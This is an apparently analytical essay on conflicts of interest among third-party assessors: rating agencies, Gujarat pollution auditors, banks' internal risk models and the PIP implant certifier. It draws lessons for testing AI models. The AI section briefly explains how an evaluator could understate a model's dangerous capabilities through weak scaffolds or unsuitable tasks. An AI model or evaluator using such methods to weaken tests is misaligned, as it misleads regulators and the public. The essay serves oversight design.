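In the RIT model, the agency is the intermediary and the bank that holds the security is the target. But the agency's customer is usually the issuer, the company or investment bank that sells the security. A high grade helps the issuer sell the security, and it also suits the bank that buys it, because the bank needs less capital. The buyer loses money if the grade is wrong, but the loss may not come for years. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, describes the agencies as selling "regulatory licenses". On this view, an issuer pays for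 access to regulated investors and would keep paying even if the grade contained no information.

### Payment, shopping and models

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, and Kruck puts their fees at 80% to 95% of the agencies' income. The agencies reply that nobody would buy their ratings if they became known for selling favorable ones. That argument weakens as the money at stake grows. In April 2010, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee heard that the three agencies' combined annual revenue had doubled, from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from rating complex products.

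An issuer may also be able to ask several agencies for their opinion and hire the most generous. This inflates grades even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, the most favourable opinion will on average be too favourable by about 0.85 standard deviations, and investors will see only that one. In practice issuers had less choice, at least with the two biggest agencies. "You basically have to go to Moody's and S&P," said one banker quoted by Kruck. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, found that Moody's had given way to pressure from the firms that paid it and to its own drive for market share. Adding competitors might not have helped, since a new agency could win business most easily by being lenient.

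The agencies' models had a separate weakness that would have caused trouble even if investors had paid for the ratings. The products that mattered most were mortgage-backed securities, which an investment bank creates by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses nothing until the others are gone. In a typical pool of riskier mortgages, 80% to 95% of the value was rated AAA.

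Whether the top tranche deserves that grade depends on how many borrowers default at the same time. In a made-up pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche starts to lose money once more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to the top tranche is about one in 50 million. But there might instead be a 5% chance of a slump in house prices, which would raise each loan's chance of default to 25%. If each loan's chance of default without a slump is a little under 4%, the average is still 5%, but the top tranche now loses money roughly one time in 23.

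These two pools look almost the same in data from years of rising house prices. The agencies had little other evidence, because many of the riskier kinds of loan were new and had few records from periods when prices stagnated or fell. Analysts therefore had to make assumptions about a slump, and those assumptions largely determined the grade.

Someone reading the grade could not see the assumption. "AAA" is the extreme case of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, since it reduces a model, its data and guesses about house prices to three letters. Some very senior people did not examine the analysis behind the grade. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a position of many billions of dollars in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

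### What happened to the AAA securities

Moody's gave AAA grades to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Commission. Only six private-sector companies in the United States held that grade in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave AAA grades to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and 83% of those graded AAA that year were later downgraded. The Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It attributed Moody's failures to pressure from customers, flawed computer models, too few staff and resources despite record profits, and a lack of meaningful public oversight.

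The downgrades came quickly once borrowers began to default. Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 of them in November 2007 alone, including 500 tranches that fell by more than ten notches. A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, and a fall of ten takes a AAA security below investment grade. Partnoy told The New York Times in 2008 that the agencies had behaved more like "gate openers" than gatekeepers.

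However, a downgraded security may still pay in full. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, and that the AAA tranches of subprime pools, made up of loans to borrowers with poor credit, had done particularly well. They call the misrating of AAA securities modest and dispute that it was a major cause of the crisis.

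Their result is a serious objection to using the 83% figure to measure how wrong the agencies were, but it seems less damaging to the case against relying on grades. A loss of 2.3% is more than the 1.6% capital that a US bank had to hold against a AAA security, although interest payments would have covered part of the difference. Securities issued later in the boom did worse than earlier ones, except for the subprime AAA tranches. The study also covers mortgage securities but not collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged the lower tranches of mortgage securities and had AAA tranches of their own. The Commission's staff reported in *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* that Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007.

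The rules could also cause a bank to lose money when a security was downgraded. Under the 2001 weights, a security that fell from AAA to BB required ten times as much capital, even if every homeowner in the pool was still paying. A bank short of capital in 2008 would have had to raise more or sell assets while other banks were trying to do the same. A mistaken rating would have done less harm if regulators had not tied capital requirements to it.

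### Why the agencies kept their power

After the crisis almost everyone in Washington wanted to reduce the agencies' role. Kruck asks why this was so much harder than giving them the role. He predicts that a regulator will struggle more to remove an intermediary that had more power of its own at the start, received more authority from the regulator, and held its role for longer. All three factors were strong in the case of the rating agencies.

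Part of the explanation is that a regulator depends materially on an intermediary when it needs what the intermediary provides and cannot easily get it elsewhere. This dependence grows over time, because a regulator that can look up a grade has no reason to hire credit analysts or encourage substitutes. By 2008 US regulators had written rules that required a measure of credit risk for nearly every kind of security, and they had nobody of their own who could produce one.

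The other part concerns habits and beliefs. When a regulator treats a grade as good enough for its own rules, investors take this as a sign that they can rely on it too. They write grades into their contracts and investment policies, and each investor keeps using them because the others do. In Kruck's invented example, a regulator gives an agency ten units of power, and 25 years later the agency has used them to gain a hundred more. If the regulator then takes back its ten, the agency loses little of its power.

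Moody's total revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. That growth fits Kruck's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which investors find ratings useful and would have bought them under any rules. Kruck accepts that the agencies had expertise and standing that did not come from the state. Because he studied only one industry, he can't say how much of their staying power came from regulators, and he calls for comparisons with cases in which regulators succeeded in removing an intermediary.

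His account implies a trade-off for a regulator that cannot run its own tests. It will want the most capable intermediary, to make up for the capabilities it lacks, but that intermediary will also be the hardest to control or replace when their interests diverge.

### Taking the ratings out

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began removing references to credit ratings from its rules in 2009. No other federal agency followed at first, and in 2010 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made money market funds rely on ratings more. Federal rules still contained about 2,000 references to ratings in early 2010. Congress responded that year with the Dodd-Frank Act, which removed references to ratings from the statutes and gave every federal agency one year to find and replace those in its own regulations.

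Regulators struggled to find a replacement for ratings. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that without them, capital rules might no longer distinguish between safe and risky assets. Regulators also considered market prices, since investors demand a higher return on debt they distrust. But prices tend to signal low risk in a boom and high risk in a slump, so rules based on them would amplify both. Hardly anyone wanted a government rating agency. The Federal Reserve said that supervisors "generally do not have the resources" to rate individual assets at hundreds of institutions.

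In several rules, regulators turned to the banks' own internal ratings. This removed the outside agency but made the conflict of interest more direct, because the assessor was now a department of the firm being assessed. Small banks could not easily produce such ratings, and policymakers worried that large banks would rate in their own favor, so regulators often kept the outside ratings as well.

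According to Kruck, regulators had implemented only a minority of Dodd-Frank's requirements on ratings by the end of 2016. The SEC had removed references to ratings from several sets of rules in 2011 and 2013, but many of its other rules still contained them. Kruck measures the share of requirements carried out, which does not show how many of the 2,000 references were left or how important they were, and a rule about bank capital matters far more than one about a disclosure form. After seeing the American difficulties, the European Union decided in 2013 not to hurry.

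Dodd-Frank also gave the SEC more power over the rating agencies, which had to register, disclose their methods and track records, tighten their internal controls and accept more legal liability. Kruck thinks these rules may have strengthened the agencies, because government supervision makes their ratings look more official and the rules are harder for new competitors to meet than for Moody's.

Issuers kept paying the agencies that rated their securities. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had done little about this conflict of interest, and that a Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. A ranking would have given agencies some incentive to be accurate, but it takes years to learn whether a mortgage security was safe, and an agency could earn a great deal in the meantime.

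### The audit trial in Gujarat

It is hard to tell from the ratings crisis alone whether payment by issuers corrupted the grades or whether analysts shared the general optimism about housing. Two studies from 2011 suggest that payment mattered. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their grades for the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But neither pair of researchers could control who paid the agencies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who cite both studies, could control who paid the auditors of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and they reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*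 (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, renewed every two years, which they could lose for a false report, and they could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. These safeguards were strong on paper, but nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

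The trial covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed a private audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced return visits, known as back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

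Toward the end of the second year the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

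If plants had been saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the back-checks would also have piled up just under the limit. Instead, they were spread widely on both sides of it. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who didn't want to pay for a measurement could write down a number slightly under the limit, whatever the plant was emitting, and expect no questions.

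Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut this by about 80%. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of the new reports were still in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

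Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants slightly above it. Owners of moderately dirty plants therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

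The trial cannot show which part of the new system caused the improvement, because random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, but the bonus started everywhere under the new system at once, so another change at that time could explain the rise. Auditors who had just had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old system began reporting more accurately at plants under that system, which suggests that the risk of detection had its own effect.

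Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to work only in combination. If nobody checked their work, auditors would probably accept a higher fee without auditing any better. With back-checks alone, they would still have a reputation for leniency to protect. This is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning, not on the trial. A government that copied only central payment, perhaps the easiest part to explain to a legislature, could not count on the same results.

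### From factory emissions to AI models

The trial's most transferable finding is that the same firms, with the same training and equipment, reported differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them. That is a reason to worry about any assessor hired by the firm it assesses, including the evaluators that AI developers hire, even if nobody doubts their integrity. It doesn't show that those evaluators misreport. An audit in Gujarat was a cheap formality that almost nobody read, while AI evaluators publish for specialists who may notice a strange result.

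The remedy is harder to apply to AI models, because back-checks depend on repeatable measurement. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney, by the same standard procedure, about ten days after the auditor, and a large difference was good evidence of a false report. But two honest testers of an AI model can easily disagree. Suppose a model's true success rate at a simulated attack is 30%, the rate AISI observed for Mythos Preview in April. A second tester who made ten attempts would get at most one success or at least six about one time in five. A bonus for agreement would then mostly reward luck, unless it was averaged over many tasks, as the Gujarat bonus was averaged over nine pollutants.

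Pollution also has a legal limit, which Duflo and colleagues needed to count false reports of compliance and to notice the pile-up of readings just below it. There is no agreed limit on how well a model may hack a network. Even if regulators set one, there are only a few frontier models at any time, and a suspicious pattern that is obvious among hundreds of factories would not be visible among six models.

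Without a limit, an evaluator that wanted to please a developer would not need to invent numbers. It could give the model fewer tokens, a clumsier scaffold or unsuitable tasks, and then accurately report a low score. A Gujarat-style back-check would repeat the test under the same conditions, produce much the same score and reveal nothing wrong. A second tester would therefore need the freedom to choose its own conditions and enough access to the model to apply them.

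The rest of the scheme was possible because Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to accept an auditor the plant had not chosen, and could cut off the electricity of a plant that polluted too much. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. A bank supervisor cannot send a tester to an AI developer, or order the developer to change the model if the tester finds something alarming.

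## Banks that model their own risk for the supervisor

Bank supervisors can inspect a bank, read its files and order it to change its practices, but they still let many large banks measure their own risk. The results determine how much capital those banks must hold. Researchers have compared the banks' figures with one another and with later losses, so there is good evidence on what happens when a regulated firm supplies the measurements used to regulate it.

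### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

Under the first Basel agreement of 1988, an ordinary unsecured loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%, so the bank needed capital equal to 8% of the loan, however sound the borrower. Basel II, which German banks began using in 2007, let banks either keep fixed weights, known as the standard approach, or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, in which the weight depends on the bank's own estimates.

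The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance the borrower will fail to pay within the next year. Loss given default is the share of the loan the bank would then lose. For a $100 million loan with a 1.5% probability of default and a 35% loss given default, the expected loss is $525,000 a year. Capital has to cover the much larger losses of a very bad year, so regulators wrote a formula that turns the bank's estimates into a risk weight.

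*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives the example of a typical corporate loan. If the bank lowers its estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8%, the risk weight falls from 90% to 75%. On $100 million, the required capital falls from $7.2 million to $6 million, although nothing about the borrower has changed. A supervisor would struggle to prove the lower estimate wrong, because in a portfolio of 100 such loans the two estimates differ by less than one default a year.

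For shares, bonds and other assets that a bank trades, the usual measure of risk is value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $50 million at 99% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be. Under the rules in force during the 2008 crisis, the bank multiplied this figure by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR of $158 million, then multiplied that by at least three, so it needed at least about $474 million of capital. A model that halved the VaR would also have halved the capital required.

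Supervisors had to approve a model before a bank could use it to set capital. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that it was suitable for measuring and managing risk. It then had to validate the model every year. But *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. The supervisor could examine how the bank reached its estimates but did not produce its own.

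### Lower estimates where they saved capital

German banks moved to the new approach in stages because supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time. For several years, one bank's estimate of a company's chance of defaulting within a year might affect that bank's capital, while another bank's estimate of the same company's chance did not. Behn and colleagues compared such pairs of estimates using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, with data up to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample had applied to use their own models, but those banks had made about half of the loans.

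For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital than when they did not. At the median probability of default, this reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The lower estimates were also less accurate. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The same banks' estimates for loans still under the standard approach did not have this bias, which counts against a recession as the explanation. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, so their lending staff seem to have understood the risk better than the official estimates suggest.

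This need not have involved fraud. A bank chooses which data to use, which variables to include and when a loan officer may override the result, so it can arrive at a convenient number through choices that are each defensible. The problem was worst in loans made after the reform; banks did not simply lower their risk estimates for existing loans when they moved them to the new approach. Behn and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

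Evidence from the United States links low risk estimates to a shortage of capital. Plosser and Santos compared the estimates that 15 banks made from 2010 to 2013, using large loans that several banks had made jointly, so that they could compare estimates for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates of default risk were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it. A bank's estimated probability of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point its main capital ratio was lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with less and more capital was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

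These comparisons cannot show which bank was right. A bank with little capital might just be more optimistic about everything. However, the pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which there is less public information to contradict the bank. The findings still call for some caution because the sample included banks on a trial run, whose estimates did not yet determine their capital. Those banks had no immediate saving to gain, though they might have been preparing favourable methods for later use.

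Trading risk is easier to check, because a bank learns every day whether its losses exceeded its VaR. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often this happened at 16 large commercial banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2013. With an accurate 99% model, losses should exceed VaR about 0.63 times a quarter. The average was 0.54, but it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. Anyone checking the models before the crisis would have concluded that they were, if anything, too cautious.

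Markets became much more volatile in the crisis, so the jump alone does not show that banks were hiding anything. Begley and colleagues therefore controlled for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its VaR 1.17 more times in the following quarter, an increase more than twice the sample average. Banks short of capital evidently tended to understate their risk when their supervisors most needed to know about it.

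The penalty for a bad VaR model was also rather weak. The multiplier of three rose if losses exceeded VaR five or more times in a year, and reached its maximum of four at ten. A bank that reported half its true VaR would hold capital of only twice its true VaR even at the maximum multiplier, while an honest bank would hold three times. The supervisor could remove this advantage only by also forcing the bank to correct its model.

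### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders put some of this into credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The net face value of these contracts tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The trades were so large that other traders nicknamed the person behind them the London Whale. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

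In January the trades pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million at 95% confidence, and the whole bank over a separate limit. Senior executives, including chief executive Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the limits. Meanwhile the office hurried to replace the VaR model. Patrick Hagan, who designed the new one, worked with the traders and had never built a VaR model before. The bank's internal reviewers found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but the bank approved the model on 30 January without waiting for the fixes and never completed them.

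For 27 January, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. Changing models moved the office from $37 million over its normal limit to $29 million under it, with the same trades. Someone had recommended cutting the limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the office would have been within that limit too. The traders kept buying, and in May the bank returned to the old model after finding formula errors and error-prone manual data entry in the new one.

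JPMorgan sent its supervisor, the OCC, copies of internal emails about the new model, and the OCC knew in advance that the bank expected the change to cut the office's VaR by 44%. The OCC also received routine reports of broken risk limits. The office exceeded its limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April. The Subcommittee found no evidence that the OCC had reviewed these reports when they arrived or asked about the trades behind them.

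This was partly because the OCC knew very little about the portfolio. JPMorgan had barely mentioned it before 2012, and in January 2012 the bank told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio. An examiner who believed this may not have found a falling VaR strange. In February and March the bank left important data about the office out of its standard reports, and the OCC did not notice.

It was also unclear whether anyone at the OCC had to make a decision. The Subcommittee wrote in its summary that JPMorgan should have obtained the OCC's approval for the new model, but it also explained that banks need approval only for models used to calculate required capital, not for those used only to manage risk internally. The OCC later found that several of the bank's VaR models had lacked required approvals. In practice, the OCC received a routine notice of the change, and nothing happened if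 nobody replied.

The OCC learned about the trades from newspapers on 6 April. It asked questions, accepted JPMorgan's reassurances and by the end of the month considered the matter closed. The bank's chief financial officer had meanwhile told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". The bank had never described them in a regular report to the OCC, but it steadily supplied other documents, which made the claim easier to believe. In January 2013, after an internal review of its mistakes, the OCC ordered the bank to correct its practices.

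In February another of the bank's own risk measures gave a more alarming figure, a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, which staff in the office dismissed as "garbage". The portfolio eventually lost $6.2 billion, but the closeness is partly luck, because the figure was an estimate of an extreme loss, not a forecast. In March Hagan proposed dividing the positions between two capital models to produce the lowest total. A colleague advised him by phone not to put such things in emails, and the bank then let him design the initial split. A supervisor who examined either model separately would not have seen the effect of choosing between them.

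### Checks on banks and their equivalents for AI

Supervisors can compare banks' risk estimates, as Plosser and Santos did, because several banks often lend to the same company. AI developers mostly test their own models, so there is usually no second developer's estimate for comparison. A state testing institute can supply one by testing the same model, or by giving all models the same tasks. But with only a handful of developers, it is hard to tell a biased result from an unusual model. Plosser and Santos also warn that comparison can create a "beauty contest" in which banks report what they expect other banks to report. And comparison reveals nothing if everyone shares a mistaken assumption, as the credit rating agencies largely did about house prices.

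Testing predictions against outcomes works well when there are many outcomes. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its estimated 99% VaR on 5% of days instead of 1%. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank has less than a 1% chance of four or fewer such days, the most it can have without a penalty. Now suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of its model causing a catastrophe at 1%, and the true figure is again 5%. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, compared with 90% if the developer was right. A regulator would learn very little from ten years without one, and by then the model would be long out of date.

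Loans fall somewhere in between, and checking banks' default estimates still took a long time. *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight*, by the consultancy Advisori, describes a 2026 European Banking Authority paper that compares estimated with actual defaults at every EU bank using the internal ratings-based approach. Most earlier studies by supervisors covered a single country. AI developers make some predictions that outsiders could test sooner, such as how often a safeguard will block a harmful request. Millions of conversations after release would show whether such a prediction was right, but the developer holds the records.

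Supervisors can inspect models on site even where firms and disasters are few. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, in a project that began in 2016. Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 30% of them serious. The resulting limits and model changes raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, that is roughly €22 billion of capital. Not all of the shortcomings came from banks gaming the rules. The ECB attributes some to unclear rules and to differences in how countries had interpreted them, and it concluded that banks could go on using their models.

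The inspectors had particular difficulty with loans to large companies and other banks, which rarely default. Some banks could not find representative loss data and based their estimates on something else. The ECB therefore limited the use of these models so that banks would not hold too little capital while they worked on the problem.

Inspectors could do similar work at an AI developer by reading test logs, repeating runs and asking why the developer chose a particular scaffold. This is probably the most promising of the banking methods for AI. But a bank that refuses to cooperate can lose permission to use its own risk model, whereas an AI developer needs no such permission. Even outsiders who review a developer's account of its own risks, such as Anthropic's risk reports, depend on the developer for access. Inspection might also discourage a developer from running tests whose results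 it would have to hand over.

An output floor limits the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to find the error. Under the final Basel III standards of 2017, a bank must count its total risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standard approach. If the standard total is $100 billion, the bank must hold capital against at least $72.5 billion, whatever its models produce. The floor limits only large reductions, so a bank whose loans all resembled the earlier example could cut its average risk weight from 90% to 75% and still be above the floor.

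Regulators have gone further where data are scarcest. Under Basel III, banks can no longer use their own estimates of loss given default for some types of loan that rarely default. The Basel Committee has also rejected internal models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, mistakes and system failures. Severe harm from AI resembles these cases more than daily trading losses, which is a reason not to let a developer's own estimate determine which precautions the developer takes.

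A floor for AI would be a set of precautions that applied however reassuring the developer's tests were. It might cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Computing is easier to check than dangerous capability but only loosely related to it. Developers would also have a reason to make models just below the threshold as capable as possible, much as banks favoured the riskier loans under Basel I. A bank supervisor could also impose a floor on banks, for instance by requiring a person to approve large payments however well the AI system that prepared them had scored in its developer's tests.

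## Private certifiers of medical devices and the PIP breast implants

Like the factories in Gujarat that picked their own auditors, makers of medical devices in Europe choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their products. In the system's best-known failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone for about ten years. Its German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company regularly and concluded each time that its quality system complied with the rules. *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (Protard and Lough, 2021) reports that more than 300,000 women received the implants.

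### How a device got its certificate

The European Union's *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* set the rules for most of PIP's existence. A manufacturer had to show that its device met essential health and safety requirements before giving it the CE mark, which allowed it to be sold in every member state. Makers of the lowest-risk devices could declare compliance themselves. The rest needed a certificate from a notified body, which they could choose from any EU country.

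For the riskiest devices, which have included breast implants since 2003, the notified body examined a design dossier describing the product's materials, manufacture and tests. It also audited the quality system, the manufacturer's procedures for controlling its own production. If satisfied, it issued a certificate for each and returned about once a year. Afssaps, then the French health products agency, describes this process in *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a review of its own dealings with PIP.

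The notified body gave its audit reports to the manufacturer. It told the authority that had appointed it which certificates it had issued, suspended or refused, but had to hand over the supporting documents only on request. TÜV Rheinland had been appointed by a German authority, while Afssaps oversaw devices on the French market, so Afssaps did not automatically see what TÜV Rheinland had found at PIP's factory in France.

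Afssaps had between five and nine device inspectors from 2000 to 2011, for close to two million products and several thousand firms. At its 2009 rate of 59 inspections a year, it would have needed decades to visit every firm once. The certification arrangement made sense as trade policy, because a firm with one certificate did not have to satisfy each national authority separately, but it left those authorities mostly reacting to complaints.

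### A decade of compliant audits

PIP told regulators that it filled its silicone implants with a medical gel from the supplier NuSil, but most of them contained a gel that PIP mixed itself. This gel was at least 90% industrial silicone oil, with a small amount of a product that electronics firms use to protect components. PIP had no written procedure for making the gel and no tests showing that it was safe in the body.

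An investigator from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited PIP's factory in May 2000 and found at least 11 deviations from good manufacturing practice, according to the journalist Yukhananov. In a warning letter of 22 June, the FDA said the faults might be a sign of "serious underlying problems" in manufacturing and quality assurance, according to AFP's *US warned French implant maker as far back as 2000* (2011). The letter concerned saline implants and would not have exposed the silicone fraud. The French authorities could still have used it, but they did not know about it. In December 2000 Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants because the company's data were inadequate, and in April 2001 it let them back on the market after PIP supplied more. When PIP described its position in the United States to the agency that September, it left out the inspection and the letter.

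Afssaps inspected the factory in June 2001. It found weak quality assurance for raw materials, and one batch in which PIP had mixed the two parts of the approved gel in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP blamed a weighing error and withdrew the batch. In August, Australia's regulator complained to Afssaps about PIP's poor answers and said it suspected a problem with the company's quality assurance. The French inspectors replied the same day with the conclusions of their visit. Their final report in December recorded every deviation as "resolved", and the agency did not inspect PIP again for more than eight years.

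The agency asked PIP to send five implants, and by April 2003 its laboratory had tested them and concluded that they contained only the approved gel. If the laboratory was right, the samples were not typical of what PIP was selling. The agency still depended on evidence from the firm it regulated, because PIP supplied the samples.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), although Afssaps lists nine audits for those years. TÜV announced every visit in advance, and it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. It again found PIP compliant in its last audit, which ended on 27 January 2010, seven weeks before Afssaps discovered the fraud.

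By then, people outside the certification system had noticed problems. In May 2006, claimants in Nottingham filed 28 complaints against PIP, alleging that the shells of its implants were too weak. The French authorities did not learn of these cases at the time, and as far as Afssaps could establish, neither did the British authorities. A regulator could have learned from such court files that the implants were failing, but no rule required PIP or the courts to pass them on.

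French surgeons sent Afssaps 8 reports of problems with PIP's silicone implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. The agency could not calculate a rate from the 2008 reports until it had sales figures in mid-2009, and PIP's rate then looked similar to its competitors'. Part of the problem was that surgeons had not reported many of the ruptures they saw. According to Afssaps' *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2012), the agency received 11 times as many reports between March 2010 and December 2011 as in the previous nine years, and many of them concerned ruptures from 2008 or 2009.

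Reports that reached the agency could also stall there. One surgeon emailed in November 2008, sent a registered letter eleven months later and received an answer in March 2010. The agency collected about 140 reports on these implants from 2001 to 2009, but its inspection division received no alert about PIP in that period and so did not prioritize the factory.

In November 2009 an informant's photographs reached Afssaps through one of its outside experts. They showed containers of raw material that had not come from NuSil, one with PIP's name on the label. In December a surgeon personally told the agency's director-general about unusually early ruptures. Afssaps questioned PIP, found that some of the company's documents did not match, and sent an inspector on 16 March 2010 with five days' notice. The inspector discovered the fraud on the second day. TÜV suspended its certificate on 26 March,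 once it knew what the agency was planning, and the agency suspended the implants on 29 March.

Afssaps argues that even a surprise inspection might not have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. The agency was defending its own record, but the events of March 2010 partly support its argument. The visit that month was announced, and it succeeded because the inspector had seen a photograph of the containers the day before and knew what to look for.

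A check of PIP's purchases might have exposed the fraud without a tip-off. Suppose a factory sells 10,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of gel. It must have bought about three tonnes of the approved gel, so if its invoices show only one tonne, something is wrong. Afssaps later recommended that inspectors routinely compare raw materials with finished products in this way. A manufacturer could falsify its invoices too, but inspectors could check them against the supplier's copies.

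### Who answered for the implants

PIP went into liquidation in March 2010. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019 (Euronews, 2021). Women seeking compensation turned to the certifier, whose lawyer suggested they were scapegoating it because it was solvent.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification existed to meet the conditions for selling a product, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody had grounds for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

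The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But it has a "duty to be alert", and if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to decide whether the certificate can stand. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of certification is to protect the people who use the devices. But that did not give patients a right to compensation under EU law. The court left the conditions for liability to each country, citing its 2004 judgment in a case where depositors had tried to sue Germany over its supervision of a failed bank.

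Because this duty begins only when the certifier has evidence of a problem, the FDA's letter, the English lawsuits and the surgeons' reports could put TÜV on alert only if they reached TÜV. The ruling may even favour a certifier that asks few questions, since it will find less evidence that obliges it to act. On the other hand, a duty to detect every fraud would make a certifier liable for any client's fraud it missed, in return for an audit fee. The court's compromise is reasonable for an honest manufacturer with occasional problems, but much weaker against one that controls what the certifier sees.

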